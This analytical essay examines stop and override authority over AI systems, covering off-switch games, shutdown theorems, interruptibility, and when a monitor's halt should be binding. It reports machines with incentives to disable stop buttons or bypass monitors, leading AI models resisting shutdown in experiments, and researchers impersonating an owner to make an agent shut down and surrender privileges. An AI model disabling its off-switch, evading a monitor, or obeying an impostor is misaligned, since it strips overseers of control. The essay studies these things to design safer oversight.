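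Treating the operator and the monitor as one person doesn't help. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers a rational person with two conflicting aims who has to choose every time. The person sometimes decides one way and sometimes the other, and so looks error-prone. As a result, a machine that is certain what the person wants will never wait for permission. An operator and a monitor who shared one switch could look error-prone in the same way, even if each were consistent.

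The people and the machine may also know different things. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the machine knows which one the deletion code is written for. Even when the person is rational, the machine sometimes does best not to ask.

An invented example shows why. Old-system code is worth 4 on the old system and −2 on the new one, while new-system code is worth 4 on the new system and −6 on the old one. All four combinations are equally likely. If the machine always asks, the person's best policy is to allow the code on the new system and stop it on the old one, which is worth 0.5 on average. If the machine asks only about new-system code and runs old-system code freely, the average is 1.5, because the person then knows that any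 request is about new-system code.

A machine may therefore bypass a monitor simply because the monitor's approval carries too little information. The remedy is for the machine to send the facts with its request, so the monitor can judge that particular action rather than the average action.

### Learning from interruptions

Many AI systems learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, and stopping such a system can teach it to avoid being stopped. Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 10 for taking a short route and 8 for a long one, but somebody stops it on half of its short trips, so it earns nothing on those. If it averages the rewards it received, the short route is worth only 5, and it learns to take the long one. It could just as easily learn to work where nobody is watching.

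Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in 2016. According to a summary by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, they found that "off-policy" learning methods can still find the best behaviour for the robot's original task, as if nobody had interfered, if interruptions stay within certain limits. These methods estimate what an action would be worth if the robot then did the best it could, regardless of what it actually did, so being turned back halfway along a short route doesn't lower the estimate for that route. Perez adds that a learner without this property may learn to seek interruptions as well as avoid them, and that only some algorithms can be made safe in this sense.

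The result holds no matter who interrupts the robot, so it covers two parties. If the monitor is stricter than the operator, a robot of this kind won't learn to shift its work to the operator's hours. But the limits on interruptions apply to both people's interruptions combined. If each independently turns the robot back on half its trips, it completes only a quarter of them. An impostor's interruptions also count as much as anyone else's. The result concerns only what a machine learns from past stops, so a machine that plans ahead may still have a reason to disable a switch it knows about.

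### Thornley's shutdown theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks whether a machine can shut down when someone presses a button, neither prevent nor cause the pressing, and otherwise do its work well. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the choice he gives it. If the machine leaves the button alone, someone will press it with probability *g*. The machine can lower that probability to *f*, or press the button itself and raise it to *h*. In the simplest case, where the machine maximises expected value, let *V* be how much more it values carrying on than shutting down. Preventing the press then gains it

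(*g* − *f*) × *V*.

If *V* is positive, the machine has a reason to block the button, and if *V* is negative, it has a reason to press it. Only a machine that is exactly indifferent leaves the button alone, and a useful machine is rarely indifferent. For example, a machine that is indifferent between shutting down and making ten deliveries, but prefers eleven deliveries to ten, will also prefer eleven deliveries to shutting down.

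Thornley proves three theorems along these lines from much weaker assumptions than expected-value maximization. Perez describes a trade-off in which patience and the ability to discriminate among options make a machine useful but can strengthen its incentive to tamper. A patient machine may accept a worse result today to control the button tomorrow. One of Thornley's assumptions is that the machine gives weight only to the consequences of tampering, not to the tampering itself. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* observes that some natural replies reject this assumption. A machine that gave great weight to not touching the button could leave it alone even when blocking it would serve its other goals.

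Some leading AI models have since resisted shutdown in experiments with artificial settings, though nobody knows how often they would do so in ordinary use.

The theorems concern the chance that someone presses the button, regardless of who. A second button can still change the machine's incentive. For example, suppose *V* is 10, each person independently presses with probability one half, and the machine loses 4 for each button it disables. With one button, disabling it gains 5 and loses 4, so the machine disables it. With two, disabling one lowers the chance of shutdown from 75 to 50 per cent, which gains only 2.5 and loses 4. Disabling both gains 7.5 but loses 8, so the machine leaves them alone.

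That protection disappears if the machine can disable both buttons with one trick that reduces its payoff by 4. The machine would then gain more by tampering than it did with a single button, so the operator's and the monitor's controls should not share a password, a network or a server.

A machine can also tamper with stop commands by influencing the people who give them. *Human Control* (2023) models a machine whose first decision can influence the human's request and whose second is whether to obey it. If two people can stop the machine, it could appeal to the more lenient one, or give a worried monitor a reassuring report and let the operator continue the run.

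### Ranking the stop command first

A finite reward for obedience cannot guarantee that a machine will stop. Suppose each task is worth 10 and obeying a stop command earns 100. A machine with eight tasks left will stop, but one with eleven will carry on because finishing them earns 110. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a larger reward only raises the limit, since the number of tasks can keep growing. An infinite reward makes the machine useless because infinity plus 10 equals infinity plus 20, so its total reward is the same whether its work is good or bad.

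One proposal has the machine compare options in two steps. It first checks which options obey the current command, then considers the value of the work only to choose between equally obedient options, so no amount of work can outweigh a stop command. Under this rule, a machine that shuts itself down when nobody has asked it to is also disobeying.

Benavoli and colleagues want designers to build this ranking in, because a machine may not learn it from examples. If the examples don't record whether the human had ordered a stop, the machine learns a general preference for being on or for being off. The researchers also require a safe state, such as one where a qualified pilot can take over when the autopilot disconnects. The same ranking works less well for vaguer commands. A strict rule against killing could stop a machine from driving at all, since every car journey carries some risk of death.

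The proof covers one human and leaves larger groups to later work. If the monitor orders a stop and the operator orders the machine to carry on, the machine must disobey one of them. If its designer ranked both commands equally, the machine would break the tie based on the value of the work. That would usually mean carrying on, so equal ranking would in practice favour the operator.

### Obeying the wrong person

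A machine that puts stop commands first is also easier to sabotage. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to mislead AI agents that ran on their own virtual computers and had email accounts and access to Discord, a messaging service. One researcher, using a false identity, got an agent to shut itself down and hand over its privileges.

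A researcher messaged an AI agent called Ash under its owner's display name, in a channel where the researcher had already made suspicious requests. Ash checked the account's permanent ID and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange and took the researcher for its owner based on the display name and the tone of the messages.

Other researchers stopped or redirected Ash without pretending to be its owner. One had a real grievance, because Ash had published names without consent, and pressed it until it agreed to leave the server. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it had no way to halt itself and answered whenever somebody new wrote to it. When the owner intervened, Ash immediately reversed its decision to leave. In another case, a researcher persuaded Ash to follow a shared rule book and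 later edited the rules. On an invented "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash tried to get another agent to shut down by emailing it.

These are individual cases and can't show how often such tricks succeed. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. But Shapira and colleagues give a reason to expect more successes. The agents had no reliable way to represent whom they served and what each person could ask of them, so they tended to satisfy whoever was most urgent, recent or coercive. A language model also receives orders and ordinary text in the same stream, and can't reliably tell a command from an email that contains one.

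This is worse when two parties have legitimate authority, because an operator who repeats "carry on" every minute could prevail over a monitor who ordered a stop once.

### What a check on the sender must establish

Some forged commands do more damage than others. In the earlier case with two people, independent errors and a bad outcome of −200, waiting is worth 5.07. Suppose an impostor forges commands on one action in a hundred. Forging a stop lowers the average by about 0.05, and so does forging one person's approval, since the other person still checks the action. Forging both approvals lowers it by about 0.58, more than eleven times as much, because the machine then acts unchecked.

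At least for dangerous work, permission to resume should be protected more heavily than an order to stop, because a forged permission can do more harm than a forged stop. The comparison is different for a machine with no safe state nearby, since a forged stop can itself do harm. The operator and the monitor should each have their own key.

The sender must prove its identity with something an impostor can't copy from a profile, such as a digital signature made with a secret key. Shapira and colleagues suggest giving the agent its owner's permanent ID, which would have helped on Discord but not on a service without such IDs. The check should also establish what the sender may order. Ash's impostor gained the power to stop the agent, erase its memory and change its administrator all at once, but a monitor with stop authority needs only the power to stop it. Each command should name the run it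 applies to and expire, or someone could record a genuine "resume" and send it again later.

Identity must be confirmed through a separate channel. In another of the tests, a researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner and warning that a thief had taken over the owner's accounts. The agents rightly refused to believe it, but they checked by asking whoever was using the owner's Discord account whether it still belonged to the owner. A thief would also have said yes. Each agent then treated the other's agreement as further evidence, although both relied on the same account. They also rejected every other proof offered, so a real owner who had lost the account could not have regained control. A monitor needs a way to replace a stolen key that doesn't depend on the operator's goodwill.

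This check, like any binding one, belongs outside the model, which a persuasive message could deceive.

### A fixed rule for conflicting orders

Authentication establishes who sent each order, and the machine still needs a rule for when two genuine orders conflict. Let *s*₁ be 1 while the operator's stop is in force and 0 otherwise, and let *s*₂ do the same for the monitor. Under advisory monitoring the machine follows *s*₁ alone, and the monitor's warning goes to the operator. If the monitor has stop authority, the machine follows

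max(*s*₁, *s*₂)

and runs only when both are 0. Each party can set and clear only its own value. The operator can't cancel the monitor's halt by ordering the machine to resume, and the monitor can't restart a machine that the operator has stopped.

Under this rule, it doesn't matter which message arrives first or how often anyone repeats it. If the machine followed the latest command, a second's delay on the network could decide the outcome. The rule also gives Benavoli and colleagues' machine a single command to rank above its work. The rule can't settle conflicts over steering, because "turn left" and "turn right" have no maximum. In those conflicts one party has to outrank the other, as an aircraft's collision avoidance computer now outranks the air traffic controller.

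The rule must also cover what happens when the machine loses contact with the monitor. If lost contact counts as a stop command, anyone who can cut the connection can halt the machine. If it doesn't, an operator or agent can escape the monitor by cutting the connection. Stopping is the better default when the work is dangerous and the machine can quickly reach a safe state.

A stop command must also stop anything the machine has started. *Human Control* counts a system as shut down only when any subagents (helper programs it launched) have shut down too.

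Finally, for the monitor's command to be binding, a party other than the operator has to store the monitor's value, *s*₂. This could be the company that issues the agent's credentials or runs its servers. Ash could edit its own instruction files, and an operator can usually edit everything on its own servers. If *s*₂ is a line in the operator's software, the halt lasts only until the operator deletes it.

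## When a binding override does better than advice

A monitor's stop command becomes binding when it is stored where the operator can't delete it. Whether it should be binding depends on how good the monitor's alarms are, how the operator responds to them, and how much is lost when the system stops.

### Ten arrangements compared

In the table, "time available" is roughly how long the monitor has to act once it can see the danger.

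| Monitor | Authority | Trigger | Time available | Safe state | Liability | Return of control | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shore traffic station | Veto on departure; instructions the master may refuse | Watchkeeper's judgement | Minutes | The berth, before departure | Courts decide case by case | Master never gives it up | Notices too late (Cosco Busan, Helge Ingstad) |
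| Coastal state after a shipping accident | Direct, take over or destroy | Accident with a serious risk | Hours or days | Shelter or a beach | State pays for unreasonable action; master may face charges | When the danger has passed | Moves the harm to other coasts (Prestige) |
| TCAS | Direct | Predicted close pass | About 35 seconds | None in the air | Controller not responsible during the manoeuvre | "Clear of conflict" | Pilots follow the controller instead (Überlingen) |
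| Auto GCAS | Take over, unless the pilot cancels | Predicted impact with the ground | About 1.5 seconds | Flight clear of the ground | One owner, the Air Force | Once the path is clear | No protection after a sensor fault |
| MCAS before the grounding | Steer, repeatedly | One sensor reading | Seconds | None in the air | Boeing settled with prosecutors | Pilots had to cut the electric trim | Repeats a false command |
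| Aviation regulator | Halt a fleet | Two similar crashes | Days | Parked aircraft | Airlines and maker bear the cost | After listed repairs and training | Regulator closest to the maker acts last (737 MAX) |
| Range safety officer | Destroy | Preset limit crossed or tracking lost | Seconds | None; debris over empty sea | Launch company loses the rocket | None | Bad data dooms a sound rocket (Electron) |
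| California DMV | Halt or restrict a taxi fleet | Imminent hazard | Days | Cars parked out of traffic | Company bears the cost | After the company submits data | Relies on the company's evidence (Cruise) |
| US Commerce Department | Bar access to a model | Reported jailbreak | Hours | An older model | Company and users bear the cost | No conditions at the start | Order wider than the hazard (Claude Fable) |
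| Evaluators inside AI companies | Observe and inform | Their own findings | Minutes or hours | A paused test | Company answers for the test | Company never gives it up | See only what the company shows them |

Six of the ten failures in the last column come from missing, late or false information. More authority does little to fix that, and with MCAS it allowed a faulty sensor to cause two crashes.

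When time is very short, the decision to override usually depends on a limit set in advance. TCAS, Auto GCAS and range safety all work from a prediction of where the vehicle is going, and nobody has to weigh the value of the mission on the spot. The shore station is an exception, because its watchkeeper may have only minutes and must still make a judgement.

TCAS and the coastal state both have to direct where the aircraft or ship goes, because it can't quickly reach a safe condition. TCAS can do this in seconds because it chooses only between climbing and descending. The coastal state has a much harder choice, but it often has days to consult salvors.

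Brief overrides tend to end by themselves, but someone has to decide when to end a long one. The coastal state is the only monitor in the table that must pay for intervening without good reason. In the other cases, the operator or its customers bear the cost of a false alarm. Making them bear it is easier to defend on a rocket range, where the limits are set in advance, than where a monitor gives orders without published criteria.

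### A test for choosing between advice and command

Suppose a monitor can call for a halt each time the delivery company's agent copies a batch of records. A binding call always stops the agent, while an advisory call stops it only if the operator complies. The two differ only when the operator would ignore the call. In those cases, a binding call prevents harm if the monitor is right and wastes money if it is wrong. The test below is an illustration with invented values, not a published result.

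| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that a batch is dangerous | 0.001 |
| *h* | Chance of an alarm on a dangerous batch | 0.9 |
| *f* | Chance of an alarm on a safe batch | 0.02 |
| *a* | Chance that the operator obeys a true alarm | 0.8 |
| *b* | Chance that the operator obeys a false alarm | 0.3 |
| *L* | Harm that a stop avoids on a dangerous batch, less the cost of stopping | Varies |
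| *C* | Cost of a needless stop | £1,000 |

Binding authority does better when

*p* · *L* · *h* · (1 − *a*) > (1 − *p*) · *f* · *C* · (1 − *b*).

The inequality is easier to follow with whole numbers. Over 100,000 batches, the alarms would divide like this:

| | 100 dangerous batches | 99,900 safe batches |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor raises an alarm | 90 | 1,998 |
| Operator obeys | 72 | 599 |
| Operator ignores it | 18 | 1,399 |

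A binding order would stop 18 more dangerous batches than advice would, and 1,399 more safe ones. Since 1,399 divided by 18 is about 78, a binding order does better once *L* is more than about 78 times *C*.

If stopping a dangerous batch saves £1 million, or 1,000 times *C*, binding authority is better than advice by about £16.6 million over the 100,000 batches. If it saves £50,000, or 50 times *C*, binding authority is worse than advice by about £500,000. Even then, advice alone leaves the company about £3 million better off than having no monitor.

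The threshold of 78 is the product of two ratios. There are about 22 false alarms for each true one, and the operator is 3.5 times as likely to ignore a false alarm as a true one. If the operator ignored both equally often, the threshold would fall to about 22. As in the off-switch game, the case for giving someone the last word depends on how well they can tell good actions from bad.

| Change to the example | Binding authority wins once *L* exceeds |
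|---|---|
| None | 78 × *C* |
| Operator ignores true and false alarms equally often | 22 × *C* |
| Dangerous batches are ten times rarer | 778 × *C* |
| Monitor raises a tenth as many false alarms | 8 × *C* |
| Operator obeys advice late, which halves what the stop saves | 26 × *C* |
| Binding and advised stops both come late and save half as much | 155 × *C* |
| Operator obeys 90 per cent of binding orders, whether the alarm is true or false | 133 × *C* |

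Delay is a reason to give the monitor binding authority only if the operator causes it. If the operator argues on the telephone long enough to halve what an advised stop saves, a binding override does better even at £50,000. If the monitor is late, both binding and advised stops save less, and the threshold roughly doubles.

A late order to maneuver can even create a new danger. In an incident described in a Eurocontrol bulletin (Law, 2002), a busy controller told a Boeing 737 to descend when it was just under five nautical miles from an ATR 72 coming head-on at the same height. A few seconds later, the ATR's collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued an instruction to descend as well.

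Stops that do harm raise *C* and lower *L*. Suppose one stop in ten corrupts the depot's records and does £200,000 of damage, which adds an average of £20,000 to the cost of each stop. A needless stop now costs £21,000, and a stop that would have saved £1 million saves £980,000, only 47 times as much. Binding authority therefore does worse by about £11.7 million over the 100,000 batches. Advice is still well worth having, because the operator filters out most of the false alarms before they can do damage. The company could also reduce the damage by building a cleaner way to stop, and binding authority might then do better again. The damage from a stop can be large, as Lac-Mégantic and the stalled Waymo cars in San Francisco show.

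The operator may also have a selfish reason to ignore alarms. Suppose a dangerous batch would do £1 million of harm, but £990,000 of that would fall on customers. Obeying a true alarm saves the operator £10,000, but for every true alarm it also obeys about 22 false ones, which cost it £1,000 each. It does better by ignoring every alarm, so *a* and *b* both fall to zero. A binding monitor would then prevent about £88 million of harm, net of the needless stops. Making the operator compensate its customers in full would give it a reason to obey even if the monitor's alarms were only advice.

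The test treats *a* and *b* as fixed, which is probably its weakest assumption. A veto can make the company's staff less careful, and needless halts can tempt them to switch the monitor off. One F-16 pilot predicted that his colleagues would react to needless halts in this way. The test also assumes that the operator wouldn't have noticed the danger without the alarm, so a hazard the operator would have caught anyway shouldn't count in the monitor's favour.

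### How operators respond to warnings

Airlines require pilots to break off a landing and climb away if the approach is unstable, meaning that the aircraft is outside set limits, for example because it is too fast or too high. Pilots call this a go-around. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report for the Flight Safety Foundation, found that crews go around in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches.

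Up to 4 per cent of approaches are unstable. At that rate, 100,000 approaches would include about 4,000 unstable ones, and crews would break off about 120 of them. The rule to break off an unstable approach is already formally binding, but it has no effect unless the pilots act. A binding order to a person may therefore achieve much less than direct access to the machine. The collision-avoidance system TCAS has a similar weakness when pilots fly its advisories by hand. FlightGlobal reports that in Eurocontrol's radar study, compliance with instructions to start a climb or descent never exceeded 30 per cent, however long the instruction lasted.

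Most unstable approaches end in a safe landing, so the 3 per cent doesn't give a value for *a*. The pilots who carried on were ignoring both true and false alarms. They told the researchers that the criteria were unrealistic, and Blajev and Curtis accept that existing guidance may encourage go-arounds from approaches with very little risk. The rule also misses many hazards, since just over half of the aircraft that ran off the runway on landing had made a fully stable approach.

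A go-around can be dangerous too. Crews reported that one in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. If every crew obeyed the rule, the 100,000 approaches would include another 3,880 go-arounds, and about 388 of those might be hazardous. But the report also estimates that going around could have prevented 83 per cent of runway excursions. It recommends better criteria, compliance targets for airlines and automatic alerts in the cockpit, and says the alerts could be the most effective single measure. All of these are meant to improve the pilots' decision while leaving it with them.

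The explanation of why pilots carry on comes from a survey of 2,340 pilots who volunteered to describe their own past decisions. Of the 880 visits to a survey for their managers, only 164 ended in a completed form.

People can stop heeding advice when false alarms are common, as has happened in hospitals. Bedside machines track a patient's heartbeat and breathing and sound an alarm when a reading leaves its set range. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86 to 99.5 per cent of these alarms were false. Nurses in intensive care had to respond to 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day, and some ignored them or switched them off, which researchers call alarm fatigue. The US Food and Drug Administration has reported 566 patient deaths related to alarms, according to *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*.

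Even a good monitor can raise mostly false alarms. In the delivery company's example, the monitor wrongly flags only 2 per cent of safe batches, but about 96 per cent of its alarms are false because dangerous batches are so rare. Making such alarms binding would solve the problem of inattention but would also stop the work many times a day.

Estimates of the false-alarm rate vary with what researchers count. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites one study in which 70.8 per cent of alarms were valid and another in which only 16.9 per cent properly identified a change in the patient or a fault in a machine. Part of the gap may exist because an alarm can correctly report a brief dip in oxygen that needs no treatment. Careful measurement takes a lot of work. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and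 colleagues (2014) recorded all the monitor data from 461 adults in intensive care, and nurse scientists then labelled 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms. Anyone proposing a binding monitor for AI agents would need a comparable set of labelled alarms to estimate *h* and *f*.

Operators can also learn to respond better. After Steven McCluskey's death on the escalator in Somerville, the transit authority ran a campaign telling riders to press the emergency button. Perez reports that when the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, somebody used the emergency stop within about two minutes. Two accidents are too few to show that the campaign helped, but a campaign like this costs little and gives nobody new authority.

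### Automation bias and the 41 oversight policies

People may also trust a machine's warnings too much. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less for oneself. An operator with this bias can make errors of omission, missing a danger because the monitor raised no alarm, and errors of commission, obeying a false alarm despite evidence against it.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined whether people can do what oversight rules require. He collected 41 documents: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about American tools that predict crime or child neglect. Twenty of the 41 restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", a term none of them defines precisely.

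He then compared these expectations with research on how people use algorithms. Most of it was discouraging. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, usually for the worse. In at least one better result, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

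If operators are bad at telling true alarms from false ones, *a* and *b* are close together and the threshold for binding authority falls. But a human monitor watching an AI system is likely to have the same weakness, which lowers *h* and raises *f*. Much of Green's evidence concerns judgements about people, such as who should go to jail before trial, so it may not fully apply to decisions about halting a machine.

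Green would require agencies to show in writing that a proposed form of oversight works, and to get public review and approval, before they use an algorithm. The same requirement would suit a monitor's veto. A legislature could ask for the monitor's measured hit and false-alarm rates before making its veto binding.

Automatic monitors may catch more violations than people do. Perez cites a 2026 experiment in which one detected 94.7 per cent of an AI agent's violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. That detection rate is good, but false alarms matter just as much. If one action in a thousand were dangerous and the monitor wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the safe ones, it would raise about 105 false alarms for each correct one.

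### Perez's study of AI incidents

Perez also tried to find out how often anybody stops a harmful AI system, and what is missing when nobody does. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, which in May 2026 held 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. He set aside 80 to develop his coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400, using a summary and up to eight reports for each incident. He then removed 187 cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

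| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 |
| Somebody could have stopped it but did not | 340 |
| A stop was possible, but the legal authority was missing | 506 |
| A stop was possible, but the technology was missing | 126 |

Nothing stopped the system in 972 cases, or 80 per cent. In the rest, the most common causes were a company withdrawing its own product (76 cases) and a government agency giving an order (58). Courts stopped the system in 41 cases and platforms or cloud providers in 34. Automatic cut-offs inside the system were the least common, with 32.

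The 340 cases in which somebody had the means to stop the system but didn't use it are the most relevant to a binding override. The categories don't record whether anyone had warned that person, so we can't tell from them how often operators ignore advice.

The 506 cases without legal authority include COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. Critics documented its errors and racial bias for years, but the courts that heard challenges let it continue and nobody else withdrew it. An outside body with the power to suspend it might have helped.

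The pattern reverses for the 35 agentic cases. Thirty of them, mostly vehicles and robots, lacked the technology, so even a monitor with full authority would have had no working stop to use. Agentic systems were also stopped more often, in 32 per cent of cases compared with 18 per cent for systems with no agency.

The two models often disagreed. They gave the same answer in 91 per cent of cases on whether AI was central to the harm, 80 per cent on what stopped the system and 60 per cent on whether a stop had been feasible. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 respectively. Perez settled some disagreements himself and the rest by rules he had fixed in advance that counted the remaining doubtful cases against his thesis. He also rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed,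 and changed five.

The division between legal and technical gaps is less certain than the 80 per cent. Perez has no figure for how well the models agreed on it. One of his rules also automatically counted harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. He reasoned that victims mainly lacked a right to have the material removed, but he acknowledges that nobody can reliably screen for it beforehand either.

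Both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If all 249 counted as technical gaps, the legal share would fall from 80 to 41 per cent. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the result depends on one definition. The rule can't explain the finding on agentic systems, because it only adds cases to the legal side. But Perez hadn't planned that comparison in advance, and the models were less reliable at judging how autonomous a system was than at judging what had stopped it.

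The database also makes stops look rarer than they are, since people seldom report a system that somebody halted before it did harm. Perez counted only interruptions, so withdrawing a system after the harm was complete didn't count as a stop. For example, a Californian shopping mall took its security robots out of service within days after one hit a small child in 2016, but Perez counted the case as one with no stop.

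For choosing between advice and command, the database's larger gap is that it records harms and near misses but not needless halts of safe systems, so it can't supply *f*, *b* or *C*. A regulator that relied on it alone would see hundreds of hazards that a stronger monitor might have stopped, but none of the needless halts that monitor would have caused.
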